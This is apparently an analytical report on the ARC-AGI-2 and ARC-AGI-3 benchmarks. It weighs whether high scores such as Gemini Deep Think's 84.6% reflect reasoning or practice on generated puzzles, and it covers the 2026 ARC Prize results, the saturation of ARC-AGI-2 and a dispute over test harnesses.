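The model learns ways of thinking about grid puzzles as well as specific answers. With practice, these ways of thinking may carry over to a new task, where a memorised answer is useless.

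*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator in which each puzzle is a small program. The puzzles are in the style of ConceptARC, a set of relatively simple ARC-like tasks grouped by ideas such as "inside and outside". Each program combines a layout, a selector and an action. The layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells scattered around it. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the result is an "inside and outside" puzzle. If the selector instead picks the objects above some other object, the same layout and action make an "above and below" puzzle. Answers are easy to check because the program works out the correct output for any input.

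Mondorf and colleagues reviewed 1,600 generated puzzles by hand, found that 6.2% had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples, and fixed those puzzles. That error rate would be a serious flaw in a test but would probably be tolerable in a training loop.

Google could have used existing methods to generate similar puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues list earlier generators including RE-ARC (2024), which makes new examples for all 400 of the original ARC training tasks, and BARC (2025), which uses language models to write new tasks. Google has not disclosed whether it used anything similar.

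According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the loop can produce millions of puzzles, enough to greatly reduce a model's need to adapt to anything new during the test. Suppose, as a made-up example, that ARC puzzles drew on 100 basic ideas and each combined three of them. There would be 161,700 possible combinations, and a million practice puzzles would cover each about six times on average. A hidden task would then be a new puzzle made from a combination the model had already practiced.

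Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a developer from training a model on them, but the developer can still train it on similar ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper concludes that hidden tasks must differ in kind from the public ones to test generalisation. ARC-AGI-2's rules are more complicated, though, which makes it harder to cover the possible puzzles in training. With four ideas per puzzle instead of three, the example would have 3.9 million combinations. Real puzzles can also use ideas that aren't on the list.

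NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, trained on a very large number of generated puzzles and reached only 24%. This suggests that generated puzzles are not enough by themselves, but it is weak evidence about what Google could achieve with the same method, because NVARC's model was small and had to run within strict computing limits.

The forum user funkervogt (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, quoted a Fast Company article in which Chollet said he believed that OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computation in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2. By this account, OpenAI used the public puzzles to generate more training data, which Chollet called "preemptive brute forcing". Chollet's belief about OpenAI is not evidence that Google did the same.

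### The case that the reasoning is real

If Google kept its promise not to retain the puzzles, Deep Think had to work out the answers rather than recall them. Training on similar puzzles might have made the right rule easier to find, but the model still had to identify which rule fit and apply it to a new grid.

Exposure to ARC data is also not enough to score well without reasoning during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the latest language models still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning. These models had presumably been trained on many of the same web pages about ARC as the reasoning models. The comparison is not decisive, because developers train models to reason in a separate stage, where they would most likely use generated puzzles.

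ARC Prize does not dismiss the high scores as memorisation. Chollet and colleagues write that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They add that the models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those in their training, provided that the training covered the broader field. On this view the models do reason, but the range of problems they can reason about depends on their training. According to the foundation, people's ability to reason does not depend on knowledge in the same way.

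In 2025 reasoning models also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at the ICPC, a university programming contest. Practice on coloured grids can hardly explain those results, so it is simpler to suppose that the models became better at reasoning in general and that this raised their ARC-AGI-2 scores. The ARC-AGI-3 paper largely interprets the progress up to late 2025 this way.

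But in mathematics and programming, as in ARC, developers have plenty of training material and can check answers automatically. Chollet and colleagues name these as the two conditions under which reasoning models become reliable. Simultaneous gains in all three fields could therefore mean either that the models reason better in general or that developers ran a similar training loop in each.

The model could have trained on similar puzzles and still reasoned afresh. Someone who has practised on a thousand puzzles still has to think about the next one, and a model may learn something from ARC puzzles that is useful elsewhere. But practice affects how much credit the score deserves under Chollet's definition of intelligence, and how fair it is to compare the model with ARC Prize's untrained human testers.

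In their survey of ARC research, Vahdati and colleagues concluded that they could not tell better reasoning from contamination or tuning for the benchmark. They propose checking how well a system's ability carries over from one version of ARC to the next. Across the approaches they surveyed, scores typically fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Deep Think's score fell only from 96.0% to 84.6%.

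Vahdati and colleagues attribute the leading models' small drops in score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 to heavy spending on computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample, because its score fell by only about a fifth though it cost less than a dollar per task on ARC-AGI-2. Even so, a small drop is weak evidence of general reasoning, because both tests use the same format and practice with that format would help on both.

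### Replacing the digits with symbols

A more direct test for format overfitting is to change how the puzzles look without changing their rules. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment that did this. The researchers, including Melanie Mitchell, who also sits on ARC Prize's academic panel, replaced each digit in the public puzzles with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version at medium reasoning effort.

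| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% | 13.9 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% | 7.8 points |

A solver that relied only on the rule would do equally well on either version. Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the digits by training on ARC tasks, so the usual scores overstate their general ability. The ARC-AGI-1 drop is about 55 puzzles out of 400, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the ARC-AGI-2 drop is much less certain because it is only about nine puzzles out of 120.

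Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 may have read the symbols less accurately than numbers, even if it had never trained on an ARC puzzle. Language models train on grids of numbers in spreadsheets, mathematics and computer code, but on very few grids of punctuation marks. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) similarly attributes the failures of image-input models on ARC-type puzzles more to perception than to reasoning.

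The image tests by Beger and colleagues support that argument. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of ConceptARC puzzles when they were presented as digits but only 5.6% when they were presented as pictures. When o3 could also run Python code, it solved 29.2% of the picture versions but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so it had often understood a puzzle and then failed to draw the answer. A model's score can therefore drop sharply when the presentation changes, even if the model has found the rule.

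Shuffling the digits would be a useful control. If every 3 became a 7 and every 7 became a 1, the grids would still use ordinary digits but would no longer match ARC's colour code. A lower score on those puzzles would be better evidence that a model depended on ARC's particular encoding. If the score didn't drop, the model could still be overfitted to the format, because a developer can easily shuffle the digits in the training puzzles too.

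GPT-5.2 also retained about 82% of its ARC-AGI-1 score and 66% of its ARC-AGI-2 score when the puzzles no longer used digits. A model that was only replaying memorised strings of digits would have lost nearly all of its score. It is unknown whether Deep Think would lose more or less.

### Asking models to state the rule

The main study by Beger and colleagues tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 ConceptARC test grids. The researchers asked each model for both an output grid and the rule behind it in plain English, then judged every rule by hand. Some rules matched the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, some fitted the examples in a way the designers had not intended, and others did not fit the examples at all.

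In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells, with a digit standing for each colour, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer on the test grid, but only because of which digits happened to stand for the colours. Gemini's rule was very similar.

About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers relied on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is a little too low because the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules people gave, and it rises to 9% when those are left out. In the same setting, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did (75.6% against 73%), so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

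The rules the models stated seem to be a fairly reliable guide to how they got their answers, since those rules matched the models' output grids in over 90% of cases. The comparison with people is less fair, because people saw the puzzles as pictures and had no digits to sort. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have taken some of the same shortcuts if they had worked from numbers.

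These results are better evidence about whether models think like people than about whether they had trained on similar puzzles. Claude's rule about the second-smallest value is odd, but Claude inferred it from the examples it was given, which is a kind of fresh reasoning. Heavy training on ARC puzzles should, if anything, teach a model that the digits are only labels. The models are from 2025, at least one generation older than the February Deep Think, and ConceptARC is easier than ARC-AGI-2. An accidental rule is less likely to give the right answer when the output is a large grid than when it is a single cell.

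### New puzzles and Chinese models

The generator by Mondorf and colleagues let researchers test models on puzzles that had not existed when the models were trained. The best of the eight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 63.5% of the test grids. However, each puzzle had ten test grids, and each model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

That is partly evidence against shallow understanding. If Qwen had solved each grid independently with a 63.5% chance, it would have got all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. A success rate near 24% means the model applied some rules correctly repeatedly. On many other puzzles, it had a rule that worked only some of the time, or made mistakes applying it. A benchmark with one or two test grids per puzzle, such as ARC-AGI-2, cannot easily distinguish these cases.

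Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found similar patterns for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the rules and layouts were quite different. The models had therefore learned some general representations of what happens to objects, which could have come from broad training or from practice on grid puzzles.

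The researchers trained two small models from scratch on generated puzzles, and they scored only 17.6% and 7.4%, far below the best reasoning models. For models that small, at least, training on the puzzle format did not make up for the other things a large model learns.

Comparing Chinese and Western models may offer another clue. If Western companies had trained much more heavily on ARC-style puzzles, their lead over Chinese companies should be larger on ARC-AGI-2 than on other reasoning tests. A wide gap on ARC-AGI-2 would not be enough evidence by itself, because Western models might be better in general or use more computation on each answer.

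There was no such gap when ARC-AGI-2 came out, because DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini both scored close to zero. On the newly generated puzzles, the Chinese model scored higher than Google's Gemma-4-31B (58.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (45.4%). Alibaba's older Qwen3-32B scored only 10.5%, so Google is not the only company whose models have improved suddenly on such puzzles. Anyone can download these models, though, and they may not represent the companies' strongest systems.

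### An experiment that would separate the explanations

ARC Prize could test for all three kinds of contamination with one set of new puzzles, written after the model's training had ended. It would present them in several versions:

- the usual ARC format;
- the same format with the digits shuffled;
- the same rules in an unfamiliar form, such as a written list of objects with their positions.

It would also need to check that the model can read each version, for example by having it count the objects or copy the input, to rule out perception as the cause of a drop. People would have to try every version too, because a puzzle written as a list of positions may be harder for any solver.

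If there had been a leak, the model would score much lower on the new puzzles in the usual format than on the semi-private set. If it had overfitted to the format, it would do well in the usual format and much worse in the unfamiliar one, even though it could read both. If it reasoned in a general way, it would hold up about as well as people did. The test would need more than 120 puzzles, because with 120 a fall from 85% to 75% is only about two standard errors if the samples are independent. Making it three would take roughly 280 puzzles.

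ARC-AGI-3 can't substitute for this experiment because its games require exploration and planning as well as handling an unfamiliar format, so a low score could come from difficulty with any of the three. Leading systems scored below 1% on it in March 2026, and ARC Prize reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra by September.

Only Google could measure how many points practice added to the 84.6%. It would start with the model as it was before reasoning training and train two copies identically, except that one would get no ARC-style puzzles. ARC Prize would then test both on hidden tasks. The difference in scores would show how much practice helped, and the score of the copy without practice would be the best available measure of how well the model reasons about puzzles that are new to it.

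## Why 84.6% did not win the Grand Prize, and who won it

Deep Think's 84.6% was about half a puzzle short of the 85% that ARC Prize required for its largest award, the Grand Prize. A slightly better run would still have won nothing, because no competition was open on 12 February 2026. The 2025 competition had closed on 3 November, and the next began on 25 March by ARC Prize's schedule, but Deep Think could not have entered either one.

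### The conditions for the prize

In 2025, ARC Prize offered $700,000, to be split among up to five teams that reached 85% on the private set. Entrants had to run their programs on Kaggle without internet access, stay within a fixed compute limit and publish their work.

Deep Think came closest to meeting the accuracy requirement of 85%. The private set, whose 120 tasks are never shared outside the competition, is about as hard as the semi-private set on which Deep Think scored 84.6%. If 84.6% was its true success rate, it would have had a roughly even chance of reaching 85% on another 120 tasks of the same difficulty.

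The ban on internet access excludes any system that sends puzzles to a company's servers, so Google would have had to load Gemini onto Kaggle's machine to enter the competition. Deep Think's score appears on ARC Prize's open leaderboard, which has neither this ban nor the computing limit but is not part of the prize competition.

Google would also have had to give the system away. Before learning their private score, entrants must publish their own code and methods under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone reuse the work for any purpose. Third-party code and methods need at least an open-source licence, so an outside developer could not have entered with Gemini either. Google could have accepted these terms, but $700,000 is little compensation for a leading commercial model.

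The limit on computing is the prize condition that Google could least have met simply by choosing to. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe the machine as four NVIDIA L4 graphics chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each, available for at most twelve hours. *ARCANA* (2026), a paper on another puzzle-solving system, gives the same limits. ARC Prize valued this much computing at about $50 in 2025. One run has to cover all 240 tasks in the semi-private and private sets, which leaves an average of three minutes per task.

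Four such chips hold 96 gigabytes, which is enough for a model of at most about 190 billion parameters, even compressed to half a byte per parameter. Google has not disclosed the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but even a version that fit would have run out of time. If its tokens cost the ordinary Gemini price, Deep Think used about 1.1 million per puzzle, or about 270 million for 240 puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh generated about 21 million tokens on the machine in twelve hours with a 27-billion-parameter model. At that speed, Deep Think would have needed more than six days.

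The costs are just as far apart. At the retail price of $13.62 per task, 240 tasks would cost about $3,270, or 65 times the allowance, though the difference in actual computing cost was probably smaller. ARC Prize also gave the prize's efficiency target as about $2.50 per task. That is much looser than the machine's limits, but Deep Think still cost more than five times the target.

### The 2025 competition

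No team came near 85% in 2025, and the Grand Prize went unclaimed. ARC Prize received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. NVARC won the award for the top score with 24.03% on the private set. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%, while the fourth and fifth teams both scored below 7%.

NVARC was a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on generated puzzles, and it wrote answer grids directly instead of reasoning at length. For each new task, their program first trained the model a little further on that task's examples, a technique called test-time training. The design came from the ARChitects. After test-time training, the ARChitects' program produced several candidate grids and ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each one when the puzzle was presented in different orientations,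 such as rotated or reflected.

The competition's limits mostly determined NVARC's cost of $0.20 per task. The $50 allowance spread over 240 tasks is $0.21 per task, so any team that used its full twelve hours would have had about the same cost. NVARC's result therefore shows how much accuracy was possible within that allowance in 2025, which was less than a third of what the Grand Prize required.

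### New prize terms for the last year

ARC Prize decided that 2026 would be the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition, so in March 2026 it promised on its page *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* to give the Grand Prize to the top score, whatever it was. By June it had changed the terms on the page, though the total was still $700,000.

| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Prize | to the top score | $275,000 to the best write-up of a solution |
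| Awards by rank | $500,000 for five places, including $425,000 for first | $275,000 for eight places, including $75,000 for first |
| Bonus for 85% on the private set | $200,000 | $150,000 |

Under the June terms, judges would rate each write-up from 0 to 5 on six criteria and average the ratings. ARC Prize's paper award had used the same scale in 2025. Accuracy was one of its six criteria, and others included novelty and how well a team explained why its method worked. If the Grand Prize criteria were similar, a team could win it without the highest score.

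Under both versions, the 85% threshold applied to the bonus and no longer to the Grand Prize. A system that matched Deep Think's accuracy and met the other conditions could have won the Grand Prize in 2026 and missed only the bonus.

### The results of 4 December 2026

After ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December, Faisal reported that four teams had passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Chen as the winner of the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

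The prize money supports this. Faisal puts Chen's total at roughly $450,000 across the score and paper awards. Under the June terms, first place, the Grand Prize and a quarter of the bonus would come to $387,500, and a paper award could account for the rest. Those terms reserved the bonus for the first eligible solution, but Faisal reports that all four teams shared it. ARC Prize's general rules allow it to issue more or fewer awards than planned.

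Chen's score is 6.65 points above Deep Think's, equivalent to eight puzzles. The two systems faced different puzzles, so the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, which is fairly weak evidence that Chen's system was more accurate. The difference in cost is much clearer. If the machine was still worth about $50, Chen's run cost at most $0.21 per task.

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes describes Chen's model, its training data or how it kept to the time limit. Faisal does report that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline, so they could not have secretly used a commercial model during the test. A developer could still have used one beforehand, for example by training a small model on reasoning written by a larger one.

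### How the time limit restricts a score

Nguyen and Trinh did not win, but they describe in detail what was needed to run open models under these conditions. They made 189 runs on the semi-private tasks with three models, and their best score was 56.67%.

Their main constraint was the number of tokens a model could generate. Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, produced about 490 tokens per second on the four chips, or 21 million in twelve hours. The 240 tasks contain about 340 test grids, which leaves about 62,000 tokens for each. That is enough for one long attempt at every grid but not for a second of the same length, although the rules allow two attempts.

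Cutting the reasoning short lowers accuracy. In ARC Prize's earlier tests without the twelve-hour limit, the same model scored 42.4% at its highest reasoning level and 22.8% at its lowest. Nguyen and Trinh also found that when a model had to answer because it had reached its token limit, the answer was rarely right.

Under the competition's limits, the model first scored 26.81%. Nguyen and Trinh raised this to 44.03%, slightly above what it had achieved with unlimited time. They trained it on 1,036 of its own solutions that had led to correct answers, but most of the gain came from changes to how they ran it:

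- The program gave every test grid one long attempt before it started a second attempt at any of them, so that no puzzle went unanswered because others had used up the time.
- It enforced the limit on reasoning inside the software that ran the model.
- After each answer, the model wrote its rule as a short Python program, which the system tested on the task's examples. A program that passed supplied a second answer that was usually right, for far fewer tokens than another long attempt.

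Their best model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion parameters but uses only six billion of them for any one token. It consists largely of "experts", sections of the network that the model switches on as needed. Each token therefore takes little compute, but all the experts still take up memory. A record of every token in the answers under way takes up memory too, and when memory runs out, the machine can work on fewer puzzles at once.

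Nguyen and Trinh deleted the experts that mattered least for these puzzles, reducing the number in each layer from 512 to 296. This and more compact storage increased the room for tokens from 0.55 million to 1.96 million, so the machine could work on more than 30 answers of 62,000 tokens at once instead of about nine. The model reached 56.67% with a tool for checking programs.

They had less success with NVARC's model, whose released version averaged 28.96%. Training it further on 1,920 real puzzles and scheduling the work better brought the average to 33.06%. Adding up to 95,993 generated puzzles did not improve it further, perhaps because NVARC had already trained the model on millions of generated examples.

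### ARC Prize's judgement of January 2026

The outcome tests Chollet and colleagues' January judgement that engineering could now close the accuracy gap to the Grand Prize, but that closing the efficiency gap still needed new ideas.

Accuracy soon rose, as Chollet and colleagues had predicted. Deep Think scored 84.6% within a month, and by late February software from the AI company Imbue was scoring even higher. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% for a method that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to repeatedly rewrite and improve candidate programs. Imbue's software was the kind of engineering Chollet and colleagues had in mind. Google has disclosed too little to tell how far the same is true of Gemini itself.

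The judgement about efficiency looks much weaker. Less than eleven months later, four teams had passed 85% on a machine with the same limits NVARC had when it scored 24%. The simpler explanation is that they benefited from better open models, although each team could have made its own scientific breakthrough that season, or all four could have used the same one.

Imbue's results support the same conclusion. Its method reached 34% with open models, a record at the time, but 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The software was good enough in February, but competitors lacked a sufficiently capable model they could download. By November they had Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 42.4% at $0.45 per task in ARC Prize's test. A year earlier, the Deep Think preview had scored 45.1% at $77 per task.

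Some entrants tried quite different ideas, which made the puzzles cheaper to solve, but none came close to 85%. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It costs $0.000035 per task and could finish all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set, about what the third-placed team of 2025 scored on the private set. Combined with NVARC's model, it scored 31.53% on Kaggle. Very small neural networks also improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

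The case against the January judgement is still incomplete, because Nguyen and Trinh's engineering took them only to 56.67%. The winners scored about 30 points higher, and part of that gain could have come from a new idea. Their code is public, so other researchers can check by running Chen's program with an open model from 2025 in place of its current one. If the score fell to near NVARC's level, better models would explain most of the progress, but if it stayed high, the explanation would be the method.

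Chollet and colleagues could also reply that the $50 allowance, like the cost per task, excludes the cost of training, including what Alibaba spent on the Qwen models that competitors downloaded. Efficient learning in Chollet's sense may still need the new ideas the foundation was asking for.

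## How ARC-AGI-2 stopped separating the leading models

While small open models were catching up in the competition, commercial models had already passed Deep Think's 84.6%. By mid-November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored between 93% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, and luck could explain differences that small. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score too high for it to distinguish them. A benchmark that is saturated for the leading models can still be useful for comparing weaker ones.

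### When other models passed 84.6%

The table lists Deep Think's score and each later record. The scores from July onwards come from ARC Prize's overview of results, which gives no costs.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Puzzles missed, of 120 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | 18.5 | $13.62 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 18 | $1.87 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 9 | not listed |
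| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 6 | not listed |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 5 | not listed |

GPT-5.5 took the record with 85.0%, half a puzzle more than Deep Think, which is effectively a tie. The difference in cost mattered more, since GPT-5.5 cost about a seventh as much. OpenAI published the score itself, but ARC Prize had probably verified it, because the foundation calculates the cost per task.

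GPT-5.6 led Deep Think by 7.9 points, which is 1.9 standard errors if the two runs were independent, and more if the models tended to fail the same puzzles. Deep Think therefore held the record alone for ten weeks and effectively shared it for another eleven. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scored the same 84.6% as Deep Think.

The table omits Claude Fable 5. ARC Prize lists its 89.2% under 9 June, but that is the date the model was released, when ARC Prize was still refusing to test it.

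### When the differences became too small to measure

To be meaningful, a lead should be at least about two standard errors, which takes at least four puzzles, or 3.3 points. That minimum applies when the stronger model solved every puzzle the weaker one did, plus *b* more. The formula for systems that face the same puzzles then puts the lead at about √*b* standard errors. If the weaker model also solved some puzzles that the stronger one missed, the lead has to be larger.

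In February Google's lead over its nearest commercial rival was 15.8 points, far above that minimum. In early September the scores were 95.0% for GPT-6, 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 89.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6's leads over the other two were just large enough to be convincing if those models had solved almost nothing that GPT-6 missed.

By mid-November, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. These scores spanned two points, or about 2.4 puzzles, which is too small a gap to separate the models even in the easiest case. November 2026 is therefore a reasonable date for the saturation of ARC-AGI-2, nine months after Deep Think's result.

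Scores also had little room left to rise. GPT-6.2 missed only about five puzzles, so to beat it convincingly, a rival would have to solve at least four of those and fail none of the others. If two of the five are too ambiguous to solve in two attempts, no model could do that.

ARC-AGI-1 seems to have reached such a ceiling already. Ten entries in ARC Prize's overview score exactly 98.5% on it, and none scores higher. When ARC Prize announced the competition results on 4 December, Faisal described ARC-AGI-2 as "effectively saturated" too.

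### What ARC-AGI-2 could still separate

Smaller and cheaper models remained far apart. The table compares Anthropic's three sizes of model from autumn 2026 with several from other developers.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July version | 89.0% | 61.4% |
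| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| Beam 1.0, from the company Reflection | 74.0% | 23.5% |

Anthropic's largest and smallest models differ by 9.5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 32 on ARC-AGI-2. Someone choosing a cheap model could still learn a lot from ARC-AGI-2, at least about this kind of puzzle.

The benchmark also remained useful for tracking how quickly the cost of a given score fell. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the July model, whose weights anyone can download, scored 61.4% at $0.04 per task. The average human tester scored 60%, and Deep Think had cost about 340 times as much in February. The DeepSeek model scored 56.0% with less reasoning and 46.0% at its lowest setting, so ARC-AGI-2 could also distinguish between levels of reasoning in the same model.

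More reasoning did not help on every puzzle. On at least three of the public tasks, the DeepSeek model succeeded at its middle setting and failed at its highest. Each setting was run only once, so some of this is probably luck.

### What ARC Prize had planned before February

ARC Prize was already building ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that took over from ARC-AGI-2, before Deep Think's score in February 2026. On 19 August 2025, six months before that score, it published a blog post about the first 30 days of an ARC-AGI-3 preview. The full benchmark followed on 25 March 2026, six weeks after Deep Think's result. ARC Prize had set up its own game studio to make the benchmark's 135 games, which it could hardly have done in six weeks.

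The evidence of format overfitting that helped motivate the redesign also dates from late 2025. The February score may have influenced the decision, public by March, to end the ARC-AGI-2 competition after 2026. But ARC Prize had already moved its competition from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, so it might well have switched benchmarks again without Deep Think's score.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions do not help.

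Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In a hypothetical game, a player might press a key, see a small block move, steer it around, and discover that covering a red cell ends the level. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with examples. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to collect them by trying things out, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Like the puzzles, the games require only Core Knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a check against blind guessing, in which a player who moves at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though introductory levels can be easier.

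ARC Prize also made the private tasks less like the public ones in ARC-AGI-3. The designers had made the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets as similar as they could. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones, and the private games are deliberately harder and mostly use different mechanics. Developers should therefore gain less from generating millions of imitations of the public games.

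### Why the scores started near zero

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Suppose that a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 100:

```
level score = (human actions / model actions)²
            = (10 / 100)²
            = 0.01, or 1%
```

If the ratio were not squared, the model would score 10%. ARC Prize squares it to penalise systems that finish a level by trying nearly everything. The human figure comes from a player near the middle, such as the third-best of five who finished the level.

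In practice the model in this example would score zero, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a run once the model has used five times as many actions as the human, which is 50 here. The cut-off has little effect on a model's score, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, using four times as many actions as the human standard, would score 0.42%. A model can therefore make some progress in every game and still score below 1%.

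All four models that ARC Prize listed at the launch were in that range. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think's underlying model, had scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 five weeks earlier.

GPT-5.5 took the ARC-AGI-2 record from Deep Think in April, but a few days later ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that it had scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

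### From below 1% to 62.7%

The scores soon changed. The table shows results on the semi-private games. The middle column gives scores with ARC Prize's own test setup, and the last gives scores with a setup that uses the model provider's memory management.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's setup | Provider's memory handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
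| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December rows combine Faisal's account of the announced results with ARC Prize's overview. The overview does not specify the setup used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the score is too far above 81.2% to come from ARC Prize's own setup.

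The June prompt change makes the middle column slightly inconsistent over time, but it is unlikely to explain an increase from under 1% to over 60%. The scoring formula accounts for part of the steepness. A model that goes from using four times as many actions as a human to using twice as many raises its score on a level from about 6% to 25%.

ARC-AGI-3 could also separate models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3's games, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. ARC Prize may have tested the two models with different setups, which would account for some of that gap. Even so, a score near Deep Think's on ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide to how well a model could learn an unfamiliar game.

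### The dispute over the test setup

A model needs a harness to play a game. Here, the harness is the software that sends the model each new grid and passes its moves back to the game. It also determines how much of the game so far the model can see.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to two features of ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is room for about 43 grids, and a game can easily last longer.

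OpenAI replaced these features with two general settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarises old material when space runs out. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. With ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score was only 58% of its public score. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, still behind Opus 5.

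ARC Prize used a simple harness because running every model with the same software makes comparisons easier, and because a harness designed for the games can contain much of the solution. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game.

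Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) later applied this approach to the public ARC-AGI-3 games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They report scores of 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with two Claude models. These scores are a little generous because the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

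Chollet told OpenAI that ARC Prize would still exclude harnesses built for the benchmark but would allow general settings available to every customer. He admitted that this created "a potential parity issue" between companies but considered it acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

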